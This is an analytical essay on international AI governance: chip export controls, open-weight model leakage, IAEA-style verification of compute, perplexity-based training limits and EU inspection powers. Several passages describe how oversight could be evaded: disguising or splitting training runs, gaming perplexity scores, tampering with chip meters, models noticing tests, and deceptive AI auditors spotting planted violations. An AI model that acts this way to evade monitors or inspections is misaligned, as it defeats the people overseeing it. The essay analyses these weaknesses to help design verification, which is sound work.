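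The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also covers computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence for chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to such companies. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS (2026), the US office that issues the rules, said it wanted to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries, which is a form of leakage.

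US export controls on advanced chips resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, but the protocol exempted non-parties that complied with its limits. China cannot escape the chip controls by adopting better safety rules, because they depend on where a company has its headquarters. Guidance from May, which a trade law firm summarised in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences even when they operate outside China.

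A trade ban gives a state a reason to join an agreement only if the state expects joining to end the ban. Suppose access to chips is worth 10 to a government, and complying with the agreement means giving up something worth 6. The government joins if it is sure of getting the chips. If it sees only an even chance that the sellers will keep their promise, the expected value of access falls to 5 and it stays out. It also stays out if it trusts the sellers completely but can get half the value from chips made at home, because access then adds only 5.

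China has reason to make both calculations. American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times in two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide scheme that gave 18 close allies easy access to chips and capped sales to most other countries. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and the United States would take 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A rule in the Federal Register the following month limited shipments of such a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. The tighter rule of November 2026 came out the week Trump was due to visit China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions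 ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

A deeper problem is that the United States would have reason to withhold chips from China even if China accepted every safety standard in an AI agreement. The chips would still strengthen China's armed forces and companies. Morrison Foerster describes the purpose of the U.S. export controls as limiting Chinese companies' ability to obtain computing power for military and civilian AI. By contrast, when China joined the ozone treaty, the United States lost nothing and gained a market for CFC substitutes.

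Belfield expects an International AI Agency to consist of American allies, without China. He cites the general hostility between the two countries, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. The chip agreement would then be quite unlike the NPT, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together. It would be more like COCOM, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, which Belfield also lists as a precedent. COCOM was meant to keep the Soviet bloc behind, and nobody expected the Soviet Union to join.

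Denial can still be useful because it may slow a rival down, and it gives the leading countries some time to make their own AI safer. But it encourages innovation that harms the agreement. Limits on CFCs made it cheaper for states to comply by creating a market for substitutes, whereas limits on chip sales to China create a market for Huawei's chips, which makes it cheaper for China to stay out.

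*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report whose contributors include Alibaba, Tencent and many Chinese research institutes, argues that technology controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and leave less room for cooperation. The first claim is true of models but hard to reconcile with the gap in computing capacity between the United States and China. The second is plausible. The report favours a framework centred on the United Nations, where China would have a say in the rules from the start.

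### Countries that cannot make their own chips

Conditional access is more likely to work on countries that want advanced AI and are not rivals of the United States. The November rule added licence requirements for chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because chips sent there might end up in China. None of these countries can make comparable chips. If licences depended on published safety standards, their governments would be in much the same position as South Korea was in 1992, with valuable trade at stake and a clear way to protect it.

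They would also need to believe that access would last. On 12 June 2026 the US government required the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July. Governments and businesses in allied countries had lost access without warning, and the French president said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

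Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though most of Europe was allied with the United States. Most countries could not copy the most advanced AI, because the cost of keeping up rises so fast. But they could switch to Chinese suppliers, which would weaken the agreement more than Europe building its own model would.

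Published rules and a right to be supplied would reduce this danger. Parties to the Montreal Protocol had to trade according to the treaty's text and could not add conditions for each customer. An AI agreement would need to bind chip exporters similarly, so that a member in good standing could not lose its supply over an unrelated quarrel with Washington. The United States would give up some freedom by agreeing to this and has shown little interest in doing so.

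### Open-weight models as leakage

Leakage under the ozone treaty usually required someone to build a factory or smuggle a cylinder of gas. With an open-weight model, people in other countries can download it, and the developer may not know who has it. Closing a market to a foreign company's AI service does little if local firms can run that company's model on their own computers.

American companies already use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company used Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. Such models are cheap and easy to adapt. Even if the US government barred them from its own contracts and from sensitive infrastructure, most of the American economy would still be open to them. To close its market to uncertified AI, the United States would have to begin by restricting its own firms.

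By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and Gomes notes that people increasingly adapt existing models instead of just using them. A regulator may struggle to tell which country a model came from after users have modified it a few times. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives users to places where oversight is weakest.

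Freely available models also limit how much an agreement can offer its members. A state gains from joining only to the extent that the chips and models it receives are better than what it could get without joining. In July 2026, the gap between open and closed models was still considerable in hacking. British and American government testers tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski, who report these results, think the gap is narrowing.

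The gap may matter much less for ordinary business uses. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. A government that mainly wants AI for translation or customer service will soon have little reason to accept an agreement's conditions, but one that wants the best available model will still have a reason to accept them.

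Some of this leakage could stop. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the Chinese government could restrict its companies' releases, perhaps after someone used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. Running a large open-weight model for millions of users takes many chips, so an agreement on chips would still have some influence over how widely people use such models. It would have almost no influence over a small group with a few computers, and such groups may be the users governments worry about most. Models already released would remain in circulation whatever governments agreed.

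### Whether a norm could form

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn doubt that a non-proliferation regime for AI could work at all, for three reasons. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, AI needs no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Third, the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, whereas even a single old bomb transforms a country's position.

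The second reason is weaker than it looks. Uranium ore is fairly common, but most countries lack a plant to enrich it. Advanced chips are also scarce because few companies can make them. Belfield had already answered a related objection, that AI is just software, by pointing out that training the largest models takes huge, visible data centres. But Horowitz and Kahn are right that the companies' dominance is temporary. They say export controls give governments time before competitors catch up, and that governments have to decide how to use it.

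The third reason matters most for a norm. Other governments can usually tell when a state has tested a nuclear weapon, and nearly all of them regard a first test as a serious breach. AI has no equivalent event. Several governments have used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training to decide which models need extra scrutiny, but Belfield explains that the threshold is a proxy for dangerous abilities, which developers often discover only after training. Regulators also expect to raise the threshold over time, so it is hard to imagine governments feeling outrage at a state for crossing it.

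National laws give an AI treaty little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes bans on conduct, which can draw on existing law, from bans on model capabilities, which have no such basis and exist in only a handful of places. Some countries also ban practices that others allow under conditions, so one treaty text would not fit both. A norm against particular uses, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, could probably form sooner than one against capabilities. But much of that conduct is already illegal, and the norm would not stop anyone from training a model capable of it.

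Hatz reviews 43 works that use nuclear comparisons and defends the practice in general. Hatz argues that researchers can learn from the nuclear record even where AI is different, because it is also useful to know which policies would fail for AI. This is a good reason to keep studying the NPT, but it does not resolve Horowitz and Kahn's doubts about copying it. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which Trager and colleagues also use as one of their models. These two groups therefore disagree more about whether withholding chips or market access can enforce international standards than about whether AI needs them.

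History is discouraging even for a clear prohibition, because great powers do not seem to have given up a powerful military technology without having a substitute. The United States renounced biological weapons while it had thousands of nuclear ones. The nuclear powers that stopped testing in the early 1990s kept weapons they had already tested. The NPT did not require its five recognised nuclear powers to give up anything immediately.

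The pattern is hard to disprove, because a great power has so many weapons that we can nearly always call one of them a substitute. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against missiles, although they had no other way of stopping a missile in flight. But neither had a defence that worked well, so they gave up less than it seems. Advanced AI would be a harder case, since both the United States and China expect it to be useful in almost every part of war.

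Both countries would give up less if an agreement let them keep their existing models and prohibited only more powerful ones. The existing models would partly substitute for the prohibited ones. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance would look like. A group of American allies could agree on chip rules long before that, but China would see the rules as an attempt to preserve an American lead, as the Soviet Union saw the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946.

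## Could verification and safety technology for AI be built in time?

The Chinese government might accept limits on AI more easily if it could check that American companies were complying, and the US government would want the same assurance about China. No international body can provide this assurance today. The IAEA took about 20 years to learn to account for declared nuclear material, and AI models could be harder to track because they can be downloaded.

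### What inspectors could borrow from the IAEA

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess a country's nuclear programme. One is a database updated twice a day with news reports, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear activity. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard it, in some cases spending only five minutes a day. Krawec thinks an AI version, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, is highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

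Extra voluntary reporting by AI developers gets a medium rating. Companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incident reports or the results of outside audits. But they could stop reporting at any time. An inventory of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that plants send to the IAEA, gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one.

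These ratings reflect how easy a tool would be to introduce more than how much it would reveal. The database is easy to build largely because it requires nothing from the companies, but companies will leave anything they want to hide out of their press releases. The inventory would be far more useful to an inspector than the database.

Many of the IAEA's tools measure nuclear material directly, and these have no close counterpart for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of hardware for policing AI, notes that chips are not radioactive, so detectors at a border can't find them. Ansari compares monitoring a data centre's power use to environmental sampling. But enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, whereas they would have to measure power use during the training run or rely on someone else's records.

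| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | The same, for models and chips | Misses what companies keep secret |
| Voluntary reports | Fuller system cards | Companies can stop |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Inventory of data-centre hardware | Nobody can demand it |
| Visits to plants | Visits to data centres | Governments have to admit inspectors |
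| Environmental samples | Power and heat readings | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Radiation measurements | None | Chips give off no distinctive radiation |

Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing what a state declares with what inspectors find and with information from other sources. The equivalents for AI would be companies' disclosures, outside inspections or measurements, and public sources. Suppose a company declares 50,000 chips in a data centre, but customs records show deliveries of 80,000 and the site draws enough power for about 80,000. None of these figures proves a violation, since the company may have sent some chips elsewhere, but an inspector who compares them knows what to ask. The comparison is worthless if all three figures come from the company. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures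 for the computing used in training, with no independent technical way to check them.

### Counting chips, power and training runs

Chips are the easiest thing to count. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks their supply would be much easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers (Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*). A 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring factories. American inspectors checked every truck leaving a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah (AMC Insights, 2026). Fewer than two dozen factories could make even moderately advanced chips in 2023. But a chip is much easier to hide than a missile, so inspectors would also need serial numbers and a register of who owns each chip.

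Timing a chip's replies could help verify where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the question and reply take no more than 4 milliseconds for the round trip, the chip must be within 600 km of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this worldwide for less than $1 million over several years.

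Counting training runs is harder. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a run of 10²⁶ calculations needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run draws about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a power meter can't show whether the chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate.

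Inspectors could try a version of material accountancy:

unexplained computing = chip-days available − chip-days with a verified use

A site with 100,000 such chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. If inspectors can verify 92 per cent of its use, the other 8 per cent is enough to hide one run of 10²⁶ calculations. To rule out a run of 10²⁵, they would have to account for more than 99 per cent. The IAEA has the same difficulty with large reprocessing plants, except that with chips the uncertainty is about what they did rather than how many there are.

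Software can help classify the work. Ansari reports that one system recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. If it is equally accurate for every kind of job, and 100 jobs out of 10,000 are AI training, it will find 95 and raise 495 false alarms. The users in the test were also not trying to fool the system. A developer could disguise a run, or split it among several cloud companies so that each saw only a small part. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links.

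### Which hardware exists now

Ansari sorts 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. These are some of them:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, visits to data centres |
| Needs engineering | Locating chips by the delay in their replies, a chip register, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
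| Only an idea | Training runs that cannot start until several governments approve them cryptographically |

Apart from site visits, the measures that would help most with a treaty between rivals are mostly in the bottom half of the table. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that record its calculations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would then take four more years to become widespread. If work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, secure versions would be widespread some time between late 2031 and early 2034. Governments could require such features while a few chipmakers dominate the market, but that dominance could fade by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and 2036 in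 the optimistic one.

A chip can be secure without being unbreakable. Ansari argues that a government that tampers with its own chips should leave evidence, much as it would by breaking an IAEA seal. Even a government with an excellent laboratory could not cut open and alter thousands of chips one by one. It might do better to insert a weakness during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run. The inspecting side would therefore want to examine the factory as well.

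Some verification methods work without the suspected country's cooperation. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* divides ten methods into those that need little or no access, those that need the country's approval, and those that depend on rules for advanced hardware. The IAEA had only the first kind left to use at Iran's bombed sites. For AI, infrared images from space might reveal a hidden data centre but not the model inside.

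### Models can be copied and improved

If a sealed store holds eight kilograms of plutonium, inspectors can check whether any has been removed by measuring what remains. This doesn't work for a trained AI model, because a model is a file and copying it leaves the original unchanged. The largest models take up terabytes, so network monitoring may detect a copy being transferred out, but inspecting the original can't show whether it has been copied.

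A model can also become more capable after inspectors have approved it. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training. Developers can also give a model more time to work on each answer. Or they can train a large model, keep it private and use its answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. If the rule applied only to released models, the smaller one could pass even though most of its ability came from a model above the limit.

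These problems make it important to check a model before and during training, while it still depends on a large stock of chips. They also mean that a single approval is not enough, because an inspector would need to know about later changes. Inspection would be more like tracking nuclear fuel from plant to plant than certifying a newly built tanker.

### The search for a threshold

Inspectors use the IAEA's significant quantities to judge how much missing material matters. An AI agreement would need a similar threshold to separate the models that require safeguards from those that don't. Most proposals base it on the amount of computing used in a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as a second-best choice. Ideally, governments would judge the evidence that a particular model is safe, but researchers don't yet understand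 AI safety well enough for that.

Training compute is becoming a worse proxy for a model's capability. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, often far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that some of these were the most capable models available. A rule for training runs above 10²⁶ calculations would therefore have missed some of the models it was meant to cover.

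In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for more direct limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Eight days earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a measure of progress based on how well a model predicts text.

Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and during pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next one. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, its score is

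log-perplexity = −(average of ln *p*)

A lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as saying that developers would agree not to cross a limit until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

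The prediction score captures improvements that a computing threshold misses, such as a way to train the same model with half the computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls the score a good candidate for one measure among several.

Companies would have to agree on how to calculate this score. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their scores. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of 25 per cent. If the first treats the word as a single token, it scores 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50 per cent, it scores an average of 0.69 per token, though it is no better at predicting the word. This seems fairly easy to fix, for instance by measuring every model's error per character on the same text.

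Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and published his company's scores, but points out that the score covers only pretraining. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable, with 137 against 149. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains that a limit based on how well models predict text would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also supports Kaplan, finding that progress on its capability index nearly doubled in speed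 from April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily worsen the score without weakening the model. Most tests of AI have to guard against inflated results, but here a company would want to do badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its score on ordinary text is infinitely bad, though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it harder to decide whether a company had chosen unusual training data to worsen its score.

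The IAEA's significant quantities are disputed too, but the agency has used much the same figures for decades. An AI threshold could go out of date within months. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A company would take 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the older rate, but less than seven weeks at the newer one.

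Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could improve the limit later. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are a better guide to danger, but harder for inspectors to quantify. It may be best to start with a crude limit on prediction that everyone can calculate, and use the other measures to decide when to tighten it.

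### Would limits produce safety research?

Binding limits on CFCs, and the expectation of them, helped prompt the research that Dugoua found in the patent record. Pachocki's proposal could work similarly, because companies could not pass the limit until monitoring had reached an agreed milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If a company expects its next model to earn $500 million a month, reaching the milestone four months sooner is worth $2 billion, which would give the company a strong reason to hire more safety researchers.

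But a safety method doesn't replace powerful AI models the way substitutes replaced CFCs. A factory that switched to a substitute no longer needed CFCs, so each success made the next limit easier to accept. A developer with a better way to monitor models still wants to train more powerful ones. Safety research that appears to succeed would lead companies to pass the limit sooner, which is fine if the method works but dangerous if it doesn't.

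Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a method for monitoring AI models works or only appears to. New coolants were easier to test, because a chemist could measure whether one contained chlorine and a refrigerator maker soon found out whether it cooled. A monitoring method has to catch a model that may be hiding something, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. A company under pressure would look for the cheapest method that satisfied the judges. A company that found a good method might also keep it secret to get a few months' lead, though a rule could require it to share.

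Limits can also push research in the wrong direction. Some CFC substitutes turned out to warm the climate. Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held. If the agreement collapsed, companies could use them all at once and quickly make up much of the lost time.

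Verification hardware is a closer match for CFC substitutes because companies can sell it. If the largest markets admitted only AI chips with a secure meter, Nvidia would have a strong reason to develop one. Ansari warns governments against passing laws that depend on hardware nobody has built, since unenforceable rules damage governments' credibility. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this problem because countries could meet its first limits partly by wasting less. An AI agreement could similarly rely on visits and company records until the meters were ready.

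Some of this work can start before there is an agreement. Harack, Trager and Reuel (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research now could make later agreements more likely by reducing the cost of verification and governments' security concerns about it. Seismologists did similar work to prepare for the test ban.

Voluntary restraint has also begun. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). These are small steps, and competitors don't have to follow them. DuPont faced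 the same problem with CFCs, and it preferred international limits to rules for American firms alone.

### A first inspectorate in Brussels

The European Union already has some of the powers an AI inspectorate would need. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

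These powers resemble American control over tankers more than they resemble IAEA safeguards, because they depend on companies wanting to enter a valuable market. They could still give officials practice examining models, as small research reactors gave the IAEA practice examining plants. The Commission would then have trained staff and tested procedures to offer if other governments wanted an international body.

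But the US and Chinese governments are unlikely to accept European officials as neutral inspectors of their most sensitive data centres. The Commission may also see the most powerful models late, because companies use them internally before selling them and may never sell some of them. Figures Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model is well ahead of the company's best public model.

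### How much time is left

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* said in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. It put the chance of AI outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. If these forecasts are right, an AI agency that opened now would have about a year before it faced its hardest cases, whereas the IAEA held its first training course for inspectors 12 years after it opened.

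Forecasts of this kind can be badly wrong, and the group had expected slower progress until recently. But even if the forecast is several years too early and such AI arrives in 2030, the plan for secure chips fails, because that is still before Ansari's earliest date for widespread secure meters. An agreement in the next few years would have to rely on visits, power readings, cloud records and data on chip sales, which already exist.

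An inspectorate using these methods could start small. The Chemical Weapons Convention's organisation has only about 100 officials enforcing its rules, according to AMC Insights. Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, since each involves billions of dollars. The top 100 would be much harder to track, and the top 1,000 harder still. A small agency could therefore watch the leading companies fairly soon, but it would be less likely to catch those a year or two behind, which may by then have models as dangerous as today's best.

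Inspectors could also miss a small change that matters a great deal. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and gives the example of a company that switches off an important safety feature because it slows automated research. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, to give other governments time to react. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could happen within hours or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows.

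### Using AI to check AI

Brundage suggests that AI could help inspectors keep up. An AI auditor could read a data centre's logs continuously, compare them with chip and power records, and examine changes to a model's code, some of which would take a human team weeks. The auditor might also reassure companies, since it could inspect secret designs inside a sealed computer and report only whether they broke a rule.

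The IAEA has begun to use AI for nuclear inspection. Krawec describes software that ranks each item in the agency's database by likely relevance to safeguards, and the IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* discusses how the safeguards department could use AI more widely. A human analyst can check the software's suggestions in these tasks. But if an AI auditor reviewed millions of log entries an hour, people would have little choice but to trust most of its conclusions.

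Trust in an AI auditor could be misplaced. The most capable auditors would probably come from the companies under inspection or their rivals. A Chinese official would have good reason to doubt an American model that found nothing wrong in an American data centre. The auditor might also share the faults of the model it was examining, especially if both came from the same developer, and so miss them. Inspectors could use several auditors from different countries and plant known violations to test whether the auditors caught them. Such tests would expose careless auditors more reliably than deceptive ones, which might recognise the planted cases.

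Faster auditing also would not get inspectors access to sites or make governments act promptly on what they found, and the IAEA has had both problems in Iran. Detecting a dangerous three-month training run on its first day is useful only if someone can stop the run before it ends. Governments would have to agree beforehand who could order a pause and on what evidence, and the countries with the largest data centres would have to give up some control over those centres before being accused of anything.
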